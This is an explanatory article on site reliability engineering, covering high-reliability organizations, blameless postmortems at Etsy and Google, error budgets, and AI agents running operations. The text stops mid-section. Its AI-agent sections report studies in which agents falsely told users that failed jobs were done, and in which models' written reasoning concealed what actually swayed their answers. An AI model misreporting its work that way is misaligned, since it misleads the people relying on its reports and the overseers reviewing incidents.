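# Site reliability engineering: from high-reliability theory to operations run by AI agents

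## High-reliability theory, resilience engineering and the origins of site reliability engineering

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the discipline software companies use to keep large services running, such as search engines, email and online shops. Its practitioners are software engineers who set numerical targets for a service's reliability, respond when it breaks, and write programs to replace the manual work of maintaining it. Google coined the name and formed the first team in 2003. Google, Amazon, Netflix, Etsy and other companies have since developed a common set of methods, including writing reviews of failures without blaming anyone and causing breakdowns on purpose for practice.

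Navies, airlines and power companies had worked on similar problems for much longer, and from the 1980s social scientists studied how they did it. Some SRE practices can be traced to that research, while others only resemble it. The difference matters more now that companies have begun to hand operations to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools. A practice that depends on something particular to human operators, such as their fear of an accident or their memory of the last one, may not work when the operator is a program.

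### The Berkeley studies

In 1984, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that did hazardous work every day and had few accidents. They were Todd La Porte, a political scientist, Karlene Roberts, a psychologist, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. They settled on the term high-reliability organization (HRO) for an organization that runs hazardous, complex operations with far fewer accidents than its conditions would suggest. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the utility Pacific Gas & Electric. Accounts differ on which part of the utility they studied. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names the management of its electricity grid, while *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later look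 back by Roberts, names its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

The aircraft carriers provided the richest material. Rochlin and colleagues found that crews ran flight operations mostly through argument and negotiation, where the researchers had expected a steep hierarchy that followed the rules. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority and the duty to stop operations without asking anyone. Superiors might criticize the decision afterwards but did not punish a wrong one. People provided much of the redundancy. Before each landing, crews set four arresting-gear engines for the incoming aircraft, and up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening to the settings, ready to react to a wrong one. By April 1987, the USS Enterprise had taken 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, with no record of a setting error causing the loss of an aircraft.

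The ships did this with crews that turned over almost completely about every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues credit the turnover with part of the result, because it forced constant training and brought in people who questioned routines. They also found that little of the operating knowledge was written down. Manuals covered single tasks but hardly explained how to fit them together, which newcomers learned on the job, largely from long-serving chief petty officers. When the Navy tried to introduce a computer system called ZOG on the USS Carl Vinson, the original design required someone to enter almost complete knowledge of how the ship ran. The researchers judged this nearly impossible without a large special effort. Attempts to have software take over an operator's job will probably run into a similar problem.

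Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who joined the Berkeley work, later drew five principles from it with Kathleen Sutcliffe:

- *Preoccupation with failure.* People treat each small lapse as a possible symptom of something larger. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, dead gauges and alarms were among the small faults that preceded the gas release of 1984.
- *Reluctance to simplify.* People distrust the easy diagnosis. Staff at Diablo Canyon, according to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of Weick and Sutcliffe's ideas, remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced every way the plant can fail.
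- *Sensitivity to operations.* People at every level keep a current picture of the work itself, as the listeners to the arresting-gear settings do.
- *Commitment to resilience.* People prepare to improvise once something has gone wrong. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, give the case of United Airlines flight 232, whose crew lost the hydraulics in 1989 and steered to Sioux City by varying the thrust of two engines.
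- *Deference to expertise.* Decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem. On a carrier in fast operations that may be a specialist well down the chain of command.

Weick and Sutcliffe (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*, illustrate the principles with a failure. In May 2000 a crew lit a controlled burn at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, which escaped and did $1 billion of damage in and around Los Alamos. The man in charge had rated the burn's complexity on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 instead of the correct 1, 3 and 5. The wrong scale was on the internet, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed the error. On the right scale, the same judgments would have rated the burn moderate to high, which called for more people on site and on standby. At 3 a.m., short of people, the man in charge asked for a fresh crew, and the dispatcher told him he would have to wait for a supervisor who came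 in at 7.

Cases like this fit the principles well, but it is easy to find a few ignored warnings before almost any disaster once you know how it ended. Studies of successful organizations have a similar weakness. Roberts concedes that most HRO research starts by picking organizations that the researchers already think are reliable. Without a matched set of organizations that failed, nobody can tell which of the observed habits make the difference. The Navy, for example, lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but over those decades it also acquired angled decks, better landing aids and different aircraft. Dekker and colleagues report that La Porte himself concluded in 1996 that the traits might be necessary but not sufficient, and that other organizations could not simply copy them.

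### Normal accidents and drift

The sociologist Charles Perrow had taken a much darker view in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which examined systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its operators neither expect nor readily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little slack for stopping or making substitutions. In a system with both properties, he argued, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called such an accident "normal" because the potential for it lies in the design, however good the staff. Safety devices do not remove that potential, since each one adds parts that can interact. He concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power, were not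 worth having.

The Berkeley researchers accepted that the organizations they studied were complex and tightly coupled, and looked for what offset these properties. Roberts pointed to continuous training and direct sources of information to deal with complexity, and to redundancy and bargaining to deal with tight coupling. It is hard to see what observation would settle the researchers' dispute with Perrow. Neither a long record without accidents nor a single disaster would do so, because he never said how soon an accident would happen and they never claimed to rule one out. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) fault both sides for loose definitions and for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but whether that is safe depends on everything around it. Parts that all work to specification can still cause an accident through their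 interactions.

Two further ideas explain how a well-run organization gets worse without noticing. The first is normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. Each time they analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and they took each safe return as evidence that such damage was tolerable. In January 1986 a joint failed after a cold-weather launch and seven people died. Vaughan found little outright rule-breaking in this history, because the standard for acceptable damage had itself shifted. She concluded that good management may reduce accidents in some systems but can never prevent them.

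Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, supplied the second idea in 1997, with a model of where the pressure comes from. He pictured daily work as a point moving within a space with three edges. Beyond the first the organization goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can do, and beyond the third there is an accident. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by asking for efficiency, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both tend to move it toward the accident edge, which is the hardest to see because nothing happens until someone crosses it. Rasmussen doubted that urging people to be safe would keep work away from that edge for long. He wanted organizations to make the edge visible and let people practice working near it.

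### Resilience engineering

Resilience engineering is the branch of safety science that studies how people and organizations adjust to keep complex systems working, especially when something happens that nobody planned for. In *Amplifying Sources of Resilience*, a 2019 talk to software engineers, John Allspaw traces the field to the early 2000s and a few accidents at NASA. By around 2000, some researchers had stopped asking mainly why systems fail. NASA and organizations like it had far fewer accidents than expected on paper, and existing theories did not satisfactorily explain why. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods, Sidney Dekker and others looked for an explanation in how people adapt.

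This use of "resilience" is narrower than the everyday one. Allspaw calls a spare tire redundancy and reserves "resilience" for the ability to find some way of reaching the destination. In *The Bone Talk*, Cook (2020) offered software engineers living bone as a model because it remodels itself under stress and continually uses energy to repair damage. Resilience is therefore an activity that requires continuing resources. Hollnagel divides this activity into anticipating what might happen, monitoring what is happening, responding to it, and learning from what has happened.

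Dekker and colleagues turn the approach into questions to ask an organization. How much does the work managers imagine differ from the work people actually do? Do staff dismiss another department's accident because its equipment was different? Can somebody refuse a deadline without losing standing? The approach is weak on measurement. Allspaw tells his audience that resilience has no units and that organizations must invest in it before they can justify the money. He may well be right, but managers then have little way to tell useful investments from useless ones, and the theory is difficult to test.

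Richard Cook's short essay "How Complex Systems Fail" has spread further into software than any other text in this literature. Cook, a physician and safety researcher, wrote it in the late 1990s, largely with medicine in mind. In eighteen numbered claims, Cook argues that complex systems always contain faults and run in a partly broken state. Their defenses are good enough that disaster requires several faults at once, so naming a single "root cause" misdescribes what happened. Reviewers who know the outcome see warnings that were not obvious to the people doing the work. In his account, those people have to both produce something and guard against failure, and every action they take under uncertainty is a gamble. They create safety by continually adjusting what they do, and they need some experience of failure to do this well. Cook offers no data for these claims, and the essay became influential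 because practitioners readily recognized their own work in it.

### Google's new kind of operations team

The usual account of how SRE began does not include any of this. Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, joined Google in 2003 to run a production team of seven people. Companies at the time generally employed system administrators to run software that other people had written. As a service grew, it needed more administrators to handle the work. The arrangement also created conflict, because developers wanted to release changes and administrators knew that changes cause most outages. Treynor Sloss staffed his team with people who could write software and disliked repeating tasks by hand. Google later capped their operational work at half their time to leave the other half for engineering.

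Google's *Preface* to its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* credits Ben Treynor Sloss with the name, in which "site" originally meant google.com. An SRE team typically looks after a service that another team develops. Its members take turns on call, ready to respond to alerts at any hour. They build systems for monitoring, backups and spreading load across machines. They also plan capacity and write up what went wrong. Once a system is reliable enough, Google's engineers would rather spend their effort on new features than on further reliability. They can quantify "enough" with an error budget, the amount of failure that a service's target permits. A footnote to the preface excludes nuclear plants, aircraft, medical equipment and other safety-critical systems.

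### The route from safety science into web operations

The documented borrowing starts about seven years later at another company, Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods where Allspaw ran operations. He came across Cook's essay, persuaded Cook to let him reprint it in the book *Web Operations* (2010), and went on to read more from Cook's field. *Resilience Engineering*, an April 2011 post on his blog Kitchen Soap, described what he had found. He wrote that engineers should treat "human error" as the start of an investigation, and that they would never learn why an error happened if the person who made it expected punishment. He named Hollnagel, Woods and Dekker as sources, and announced a talk on the subject at that year's Velocity, a conference for people who ran large websites.

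In a follow-up post on Kitchen Soap, Allspaw applied Hollnagel's four activities to Etsy's own routines. If a team makes 100 changes to its live service and nine cause outages, the usual practice is to study the nine. Allspaw argued for studying the other 91 too, because what made them go well is also information about safety. By then he had spoken on anticipation at Velocity's European edition in Berlin, and Cook had also addressed a Velocity audience. On Etsy's engineering blog, Allspaw argued for a just culture, in which people can report their mistakes without fear.

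Some engineers went further and took degrees in the subject. Allspaw studied human factors and system safety at Lund University in Sweden while he was Etsy's chief technology officer. His master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015), reconstructs how a team handled one outage at an online marketplace during a period of heavy buying. The engineers first looked for a recent software change that could explain the problem. When they found none, they widened the search, then followed the explanation that came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a recent or memorably difficult incident. To check a repair, they relied more on a colleague's review than on automated tests. This is one case at one company, but it suggests how much the diagnosis depended on what particular people remembered and whom they trusted.

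Lund still admits people who work in software. *To Deploy, or Not to Deploy, That is the Question* (DeVita, 2024) examines how engineers decide whether to release a change, and *Adaptive Tactics in Software Operations* (Wettick, 2024) examines how incident responders bring in others to help. Researchers have also gone into software companies. SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, studied how engineers keep software platforms running, and estimated that without constant human effort many would stop within days and all within a year.

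### Descent, resemblance and the cost of failure

There is good evidence that Etsy's practices, and those of people who learned from Etsy, descend in part from safety science. The evidence for Google is thinner. *Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book, is based on interviews with twelve Google engineers about their previous jobs. They included a submarine's nuclear engineer, a lifeguard, and an engineer who had worked on lasers for eye surgery. The interviewers started with four themes from Google's practice (preparing for disaster, reviewing failures, automating routine work, and using data to make decisions) and asked how each looked elsewhere. Such a survey will find parallels but cannot show who learned from whom, although the chapter is sometimes read as a record of ancestry. Google claims only that older industries "likely inspired" some of its practices.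 Similarly, the book's preface presents Margaret Hamilton, who worked on the Apollo flight software, as someone with the traits of an SRE, but does not say that Treynor Sloss learned from her.

The chapter is more useful on how the industries differ, most clearly over automation. Google's engineers automate whatever they can. The nuclear Navy, which also broke real equipment in its weekly drills, used an operator, a supervisor and a third sailor on the telephone to work a single valve, because its officers feared that a machine would miss something a person would notice, or make a large mistake too fast to stop. Britain's nuclear industry, by contrast, had a rule of thumb that a machine must handle any response a plant needs within thirty minutes. A former trading-firm engineer described a separate enforcement team that could halt all trading, and only that team could restart it.

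Google says it can accept more failures in exchange for faster change because most of its services do not put lives directly at risk. HRO researchers had made the opposite condition part of their definition. Under the criteria that Rochlin set out in 1993, such an organization cannot easily trade safety against output, and it avoids learning its main task by trial and error for fear that the first error will be the last trial. Paul Schulman and Emery Roe, whose work Roberts summarizes, separate events that an organization must prevent altogether, such as a release of radiation, from those it cannot avoid and must recover from quickly, such as a power cut. Most web outages are of the second kind. An engineer can undo a bad release in minutes and try again the next day, and much of SRE depends on this. But the distinction applies to events more than to industries, and a web service cannot restore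 customers' data if an operator deletes it along with the only backup.

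## Blameless postmortems at Etsy

After a web outage, the people involved are usually still at work and most of the records are intact, so engineers can study what happened. At software companies, a postmortem is a written review of an incident that covers what happened, why people's actions made sense to them at the time, and what will change. It is blameless if the company promises beforehand that nobody will be penalized for what they disclose. Etsy did much to spread the practice, starting with an essay on just culture that Allspaw published on the company's engineering blog in 2012 and later reposted on Kitchen Soap.

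### The argument against punishment

Allspaw begins with what he calls the traditional view of human error, in which an engineer breaks something and the company fires him, takes away his access or sends him for training. Sidney Dekker calls the thinking behind this the "bad apple theory", the idea that getting rid of careless people gets rid of errors. Allspaw makes the same practical objection as in his 2011 post, that a company that punishes mistakes does not learn how they came about, so someone else will probably repeat them.

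He describes the result as a cycle. The company punishes an engineer, and the others trust their managers less. They keep quiet about what they did and saw, and work in ways that protect themselves. Managers then know less about how the work is done, and engineers hear less about hidden faults in the system. More errors follow, and the company punishes someone again.

To break the cycle, Allspaw relies on a principle that safety researchers call local rationality: people do what makes sense to them at the time, given what they know, what they are trying to achieve and what they are paying attention to. He cites Hollnagel's observation that people who cause accidents usually thought the bad outcome was impossible, unrelated to what they were doing, or a risk well worth taking. Investigators therefore have to reconstruct how the situation looked to the people involved. Local rationality is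 more useful as an instruction to investigators than as a finding about people, because anyone who looks hard enough can make almost any action seem sensible.

Allspaw wanted a just culture to balance safety with accountability. The term owes much to James Reason, a British psychologist who wrote in the 1990s that staff must trust the company enough to report mistakes and must also know which behavior it will not accept. Allspaw's essay does not name Reason, although it uses his phrase "latent conditions" for hazards already present in a system. People at Etsy did know Reason's work. Hoffman and Lauter (2016), who worked there, put a paper by Reason and Hollnagel on the reading list for a conference talk. Allspaw wants engineers who do the work to decide which behavior is unacceptable, because managers know too little about the work.

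### How Etsy runs a review

Etsy holds a review after a significant incident whose outcome surprised people, according to its *Blameless problem solving*. The *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016) describes the rest of the procedure, which comes from an internal course that Etsy had developed over four years. More non-engineers than engineers had taken the course.

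The people closest to the incident first write a timeline, using chat transcripts, logs, graphs and records of who did what. A facilitator who had no part in the incident reads it and marks where someone made a decision. Before the meeting, the facilitator also talks to the people others would usually blame, to find out what worries them. Allspaw and colleagues admit that some of this may feel like therapy. Everyone in the timeline is invited to the meeting, and someone other than the facilitator takes notes.

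In an hour-long meeting, the group spends 35 to 40 minutes on the timeline. The facilitator asks "how" and avoids "why", because people tend to answer "why" with a defense or a tidy chain of causes. If an engineer says that a service was broken, the facilitator asks how she could tell and when she first noticed. If she says she called the database team, the facilitator asks how she knew which team to call. If she says a decision was obvious, the facilitator asks the room whether everyone else would have found it obvious. These questions are adapted from the critical decision method, an interview technique that the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s to study how experts decide. Experts often cannot explain what they know unless someone asks about a particular case.

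Etsy (2016) published an example based on real notes. An engineer called Phil had released a change that caused a nine-minute outage, and he told the meeting that he hadn't been paying attention. The group was ready to write down "engineer error" and go back to work. The facilitator asked Phil to show what he had done before the release, so he put the page of automated test results on the screen. A colleague read out that eight tests had failed. Phil, the facilitator and most of the room saw a zero, because the page used a small italic font with slashes through its zeros. Phil had taken the blame without being pressed, and a promise not to punish him would not have been enough to reveal the problem with the font.

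People write down ideas for repairs as they occur to them but don't raise them until the timeline is complete, since a fuller account often makes the early ideas pointless. A few people who know the systems meet again about two working days later to decide which ideas should become tasks. A good review may produce no tasks. Allspaw and colleagues particularly warn against the "dashboard trap", where the only outcome is one more graph that somebody has to check. Etsy makes the notes available to the whole company and built a web application, Morgue, to store them.

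### Google's triggers and template

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book, cites Allspaw's essay and tells readers where to get Morgue. These references show familiarity with Etsy's work, but not that Google's practice began there. The chapter traces blamelessness to healthcare and aviation electronics.

Google's teams decide in advance which events need a postmortem. Common triggers are a user-visible outage above a set threshold, any loss of data, a repair that takes too long, and a failure that monitoring missed. Teams may also write one when the on-call engineer has to step in, for example to undo a release, or when anyone with a stake in the event asks for one. Etsy's test of surprise fits the purpose of learning better, but Vaughan's account of Challenger shows its weakness. A team that has grown used to a weekly failure is no longer surprised by it. A fixed threshold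 would still catch that failure, though it would miss a strange event that did little harm.

The two companies also record different things in their postmortems. Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces Google's model postmortem, which concerns an invented Shakespeare search service that fails for 66 minutes after somebody discovers a new sonnet. The form has fields for the date, authors, status, summary, impact and root causes. Senior engineers check the draft for missing data, whether the root cause is deep enough, and the priority of the proposed repairs. The finished document goes to as many engineers as might benefit. Google has also featured a postmortem of the month in a newsletter and run reading clubs for old ones. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release took down a critical service for four minutes before he rolled it back. He received two bonuses from colleagues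 and a round of applause.

Google uses postmortems to stop incidents from recurring. Allspaw and colleagues want facilitators to make clear that the same event may well happen again, and that the meeting's purpose is to learn from it. In practice, engineers at both Google and Etsy learn from incidents and make repairs, but a facilitator who has to produce preventive actions by the end of the hour has less time to ask how people normally work.

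### One outage, reviewed twice

An invented example shows the difference the questions make. Suppose an online shop cannot take payments for 25 minutes. An engineer named Ana was retiring an old copy of the database. She followed her written instructions to disconnect copy 3, but the payment system was using that copy.

In the first version of the review, the manager asks who made the mistake. Ana says she disconnected the wrong copy and should have checked. The postmortem lists the cause as operator error. Ana takes a refresher course, and the manager reminds everyone to double-check.

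In the second version, a facilitator asks Ana how she picked copy 3. She explains that she followed the instructions and checked the traffic graph, which showed no activity. Someone from the payments team points out that the graph counts only requests from the website, and payments reach the database by another route. The engineer who ran last month's migration realizes that he renumbered the copies then and corrected his own notes, but forgot to update the shared instructions. Another colleague mentions that she never disconnects anything without asking a particular database administrator, who was on vacation that Tuesday. Two days later, a small group decides to name each copy after the system it serves and to make the disconnect command fail if a copy still has live connections.

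After the first review, the next engineer would have read the same instructions and looked at the same graph. The engineer who renumbered the copies would have had good reason to say nothing. The second review took several people an hour and required another meeting, so a company that did this for every small fault would have little time for other work.

### Evidence on blame, reporting and repairs

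The best-known evidence that fear suppresses reports comes from hospitals. In 1996, Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, published a study of medication errors in eight nursing units. Investigators counted errors from patients' charts and staff reports, and the staff answered a survey about their unit. Edmondson had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and working relationships had more recorded errors. An observer who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey then spent time in the units. He found that staff in some units talked openly about mistakes, while staff in others feared the consequences. The open units tended to have higher error counts. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably reporting more errors rather than making more.

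Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. The study supports the step in Allspaw's cycle from fear to silence but leaves open the later step from silence to accidents. It also suggests that the benefit of blameless reviews is hard to measure, because successful reviews may at first increase the number of recorded incidents.

DORA, a research program now part of Google, has surveyed people who work in software almost every year since 2014. Its questions on culture follow the sociologist Ron Westrum and include whether a team punishes people who bring bad news and whether a failure leads to an inquiry. People who describe their workplace as open in this way also tend to report faster, more stable software releases and a more successful company. This correlation doesn't establish that the culture produces the results, because the same people answer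 both sets of questions and a company that is doing well may find it easier to forgive failure.

Google writes that it has fewer outages because of its postmortems, but gives no figures. Etsy judges each postmortem meeting by whether at least one person learns something that will affect their future work and at least half of the attendees would be willing to attend another. Most reasonably friendly meetings would pass this test, and it doesn't measure any effect on later outages.

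There is also little evidence on whether teams carry out the repairs they agree to. The status line of Google's example postmortem reads "Complete, action items in progress", so a team can finish the document well before it finishes the repairs. Neither Google's chapter nor Etsy's guide gives a completion rate. A low rate would be a clear warning that the reviews had lost their effect, but a high rate would be harder to interpret, because adding a dashboard that nobody reads would count as a completed repair.

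### Ritual, root causes and accountability

Blameless postmortems can easily become routine. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* is a practitioner's account of introducing them at two organizations after reading Allspaw, with a template, a guide and a mailing list. Many of the meetings led to real learning, but not all. The practitioner prepared carefully for the early ones but did not keep up the effort and had not trained anyone else. The practitioner also told people that the aim was to learn while steering them toward action items. After a talk by Allspaw, the organization adopted more of Etsy's method. Facilitators now explain the purpose at every meeting, leave the tasks for a later session, and let other engineers shadow them. These changes are sensible, but they all require more care from the same busy people who had let it slip before, and the account ends before any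 results.

A second complaint concerns the phrase "root cause". Allspaw calls the search for one seductive because it lets a group feel that it has understood the event and can get on with fixing it. Google's form has a field for root causes, and an author who has filled it in may well stop investigating. Google's defense is that the field allows several causes and that senior engineers check whether the analysis goes deep enough. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because in Ana's outage the misleading graph and the absent administrator were separate factors, and investigating either one further would not reveal the other. Still, a team has to decide what to repair first, and it should correct out-of-date instructions that can take down the payment system again tomorrow before it works out a fuller explanation.

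Managers worry most that nobody will be accountable. Allspaw answers that engineers are still responsible, because they have to give a full account of what they did and help prevent a repeat. He says most engineers he knows do this gladly. Chad Dickerson, then Etsy's chief executive, offered some support for this in *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*. He said staff would email their colleagues, unprompted, to explain a mistake and how to avoid it.

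This is a good answer for honest mistakes, which probably account for most outages. It does not cover an engineer who does damage on purpose or ignores repeated warnings. Allspaw expects engineers to say where the limit lies but gives no procedure for doing so. A review that follows an operator minute by minute may also miss a budget decision from a year earlier that left her team short of staff, in which case the managers who made it escape scrutiny as well as blame.

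### When an agent made the mistake

Allspaw opposes punishment because fear makes people keep quiet, but there is no reason to think that an AI agent keeps quiet to protect its job. The promise not to punish still matters for the people who wrote the agent's instructions, gave it access to the database and approved the arrangement. If the company looks for a culprit among them, they will have the same reasons as Ana's colleague to say nothing.

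An agent's report can be wrong even without fear of blame. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on six models simple jobs in a calendar, a task list and a mail service. Between jobs, the researchers changed a detail of the service without announcing it. The service accepted requests in the old form but did not carry them out properly. With complete documentation available, agents that had learned the old form failed in 348 runs, and in 347 of them they told the user that the job was done. A reviewer therefore has to start from the system's state and the command log. The log is more complete than a person's memory of an incident, so the timeline becomes easier to write.

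The agent's reasons are harder to recover. A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer. To test this, researchers plant a hint in the question and, when the hint sways the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models disclosed the hint in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. If a facilitator asked such a model how it had picked copy 3, it might give a fluent answer that had little to do with the choice.

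People misjudge their own reasons too, which is partly why Etsy invites so many of them to its postmortems. With an agent, investigators can also run the event again. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes experiments that test a model's explanation by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. If an agent had caused Ana's outage, engineers could recreate the situation on a test system, first with the right copy number in the instructions and then with a graph that included payments. They would need a good enough copy of the system and several runs of each test, because agents do not behave identically every time. They would then learn which change prevented the outage without relying on anyone's explanation.

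AI agents bring a new version of the bad apple theory. Ana's manager sent her on a course, and an agent's owner can similarly say that the developer should retrain the model, or add a line to the agent's prompt telling it to be more careful. Neither response corrects the wrong number in the instructions or adds payments to the graph. Retraining does differ from firing one engineer, because a new version of a model affects every agent that uses it. It may therefore be the right repair if agents make the same error in many settings. But retraining is slow, may change the agents' behavior elsewhere, and is not an option for most companies that rent a model. Reviewers who recommend it should still ask what made the wrong action look right and why nothing stopped it.

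### Lessons that agents write for themselves

Engineers remember bad outages for years, and Allspaw's thesis suggests that they rely on those memories when they diagnose later ones. An agent generally starts each job with no memory of the last unless the text it receives includes a record of it, so written lessons matter more to an agent than to a person.

Anthropic has built such a record for the agent that responds first when the company's system for testing and merging code breaks. The agent, based on the company's model Claude, keeps a file called lessons.md. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, each entry covers what happened in an incident, the root cause, the fix and the "gotcha". The agent adds the entries itself and reads the file at the start of every investigation, so that its first hypothesis takes recent incidents into account. When a pattern comes up often enough, the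 engineers move it into a longer set of instructions for investigating that kind of fault, one of which is 617 lines long.

The engineer who built the agent is the subject of his own favorite entry. He had based an assumption on a configuration file before looking at the measurements, and the agent recorded the advice to "query the data first, then theorize". The entry gives a rule that anyone can use, and it would count as blameless at Etsy. The file of entries is kept with the agent's other instructions in a shared repository, where engineers can read and correct it.

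But the file lacks most of what Etsy's facilitators try to achieve. The payments team has no meeting in which to point out that the graph leaves out payments. The agent that investigated the incident also writes the entry, which has a place for the root cause. If the diagnosis was wrong, the next investigation starts from the same mistake. Anthropic reports how quickly the agent responds to incidents but does not say how much the file contributes.

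*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a long series of tasks on simulated websites. After each task, a language model judged whether the attempt had succeeded and drew out a few short lessons. Before the next task, the agent received the lessons from the most similar earlier ones. This raised success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points over the same agents without memory, depending on the model. On the shopping tasks, one model succeeded 39.0 percent of the time without memory, 46.5 percent with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7 percent with lessons from failures as well. Adding failures to an older method, which stored reusable routines, lowered its success rate from 44.4 to 42.2 percent. Recorded failures can evidently help, but much depends on how the agent turns them into lessons.

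Later tests are less encouraging. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), agents with memory solved an average of 17 to 20 tasks that they had failed without it, but failed 15 to 21 that they had solved without it. Two runs without memory differed by about as much, so most of the apparent gains could be chance. When a remembered lesson did help, it was usually on a task the agent could already do reliably. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports a run of 500 tasks in which an agent failed 142 times and received new lessons along the way. A program compared descriptions of the failures and found that 81 percent of the failures resembled at least one later failure. Writing down lessons therefore did not reliably prevent similar mistakes, though there was no comparison run without lessons, so the agent might have repeated itself even more often without them.

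*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines why lessons fail. The researchers collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model reviewed the cases and traced 52 percent of them to something in the agent's memory, most often a lesson that was wrong. In one household simulation, a lesson stated that a task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp, although the run it came from showed otherwise. The researchers blame the way agents form lessons. A record of a failed run shows that it failed, but not which of its many actions was responsible, so the program that writes the lesson has to guess. The search for a "root cause" has the same problem, and here the next reader may act on the guess without questioning it.

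To address this, Lee and colleagues store each lesson with links to a summary of the original run and to the full record, and tell the agent to check them when a lesson is unclear, comes from a failure or conflicts with another. Across eight sets of tasks, agents averaged 79.5 without memory, 81.7 with the ReasoningBank method, 87.0 with Lee and colleagues' lessons and 90.2 with those lessons and the links. The researchers were testing their own system, and they had to adapt ReasoningBank, which normally keeps learning as it goes, to use a fixed memory. Comparing the same lessons with and without links is fairer, and the links added 3.2 points for about 17 percent more cost per task. On the two benchmarks where the researchers separated the sources, lessons from failures helped more than lessons from successes, but they also hurt performance more on tasks the agent could already do. The links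 reduced that harm.

Even a correct lesson can go out of date, as Ana's would have when her colleague renumbered the database copies. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, when the documentation left out what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63 percent of the time. Agents with current experience always succeeded, but those whose experience was out of date did so only 23 percent of the time. Agents with experience hardly ever looked anything up before acting. Rochlin and colleagues had credited the constant arrival of newcomers on aircraft carriers with keeping routines open to question, and an agent that reads its old notes before every job loses some of that advantage.

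The services in these experiments were small, and their changes produced no error messages, though real changes often do. The problem was less severe, but still present, when the experience was in a memory file rather than in the same conversation. Telling agents that the service had changed barely helped. Having them read back the result of each action and correct it if necessary worked much better. With complete documentation, this raised the success rate of agents with outdated experience from 46 to 91 percent, but took more than twice the usual number of model calls. For a file like lessons.md, the experiments suggest linking each entry to the logs of its incident and having the agent check a remembered fix against the running system before reporting that it worked.

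## Error budgets at Google

Postmortems examine failures one at a time, but a service that answers millions of requests a day will fail at some of them every day. The team that runs it has to decide how many failures to accept before it puts other work aside to deal with them. Google's teams set this number in advance and call it the error budget. They developed it to settle recurring disputes between developers and operators, and its connection to safety science came later.

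### Indicators, objectives and budgets

A service-level indicator (SLI) is a measured quantity that stands for the quality of a service. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its 2016 book, gives response time and the share of well-formed requests that succeed as common examples. A service-level objective (SLO) is the target value for an indicator over a period, such as 99.9% of requests over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective leaves room for:

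- SLI = successful requests ÷ all valid requests
- Error budget = 1 − SLO
- Failures allowed = (1 − SLO) × requests in the period

With an objective of 99.9%, a service that receives a million requests in the period may fail 1,000 of them. Over thirty days, the same objective allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage, while 99.99% allows a little over four minutes and 99.999% allows 26 seconds. Google prefers to count requests rather than minutes, because a service that runs all over the world is rarely down everywhere at once.

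Google does not aim for 100% availability. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a person whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one, and each small improvement may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one. If a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same, going from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in about $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. The right target also depends on the business. When Google acquired YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for the site than for its office software for companies, because YouTube was still changing quickly. Google treats a target as both a minimum and a maximum, since a team that far exceeds it has passed up chances to add features or cut costs.

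### Alerts based on the burn rate

Engineers need to know that the budget is draining before it has gone. They therefore track the burn rate, which is how fast the service is spending its budget relative to the rate that would exhaust it exactly at the end of the period:

- Burn rate = observed error rate ÷ (1 − SLO)
- Share of budget spent = burn rate × hours elapsed ÷ hours in the period

At an objective of 99.9%, a complete outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and empties a 30-day budget in 43 minutes.

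Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, from a later companion book, explains what is wrong with several simpler alerts. An alert that fires whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% misses very little, but it could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its objective. If the alert fires only after the error rate has stayed high for an hour, a complete outage uses 140% of the month's budget before anyone is notified. A single alert for a burn rate of 36 over one hour is better, but a service with a steady burn rate of 35 would never trigger it and would run out of budget in less than 21 hours.

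Google recommends combining several burn rates and checking each over two windows of time:

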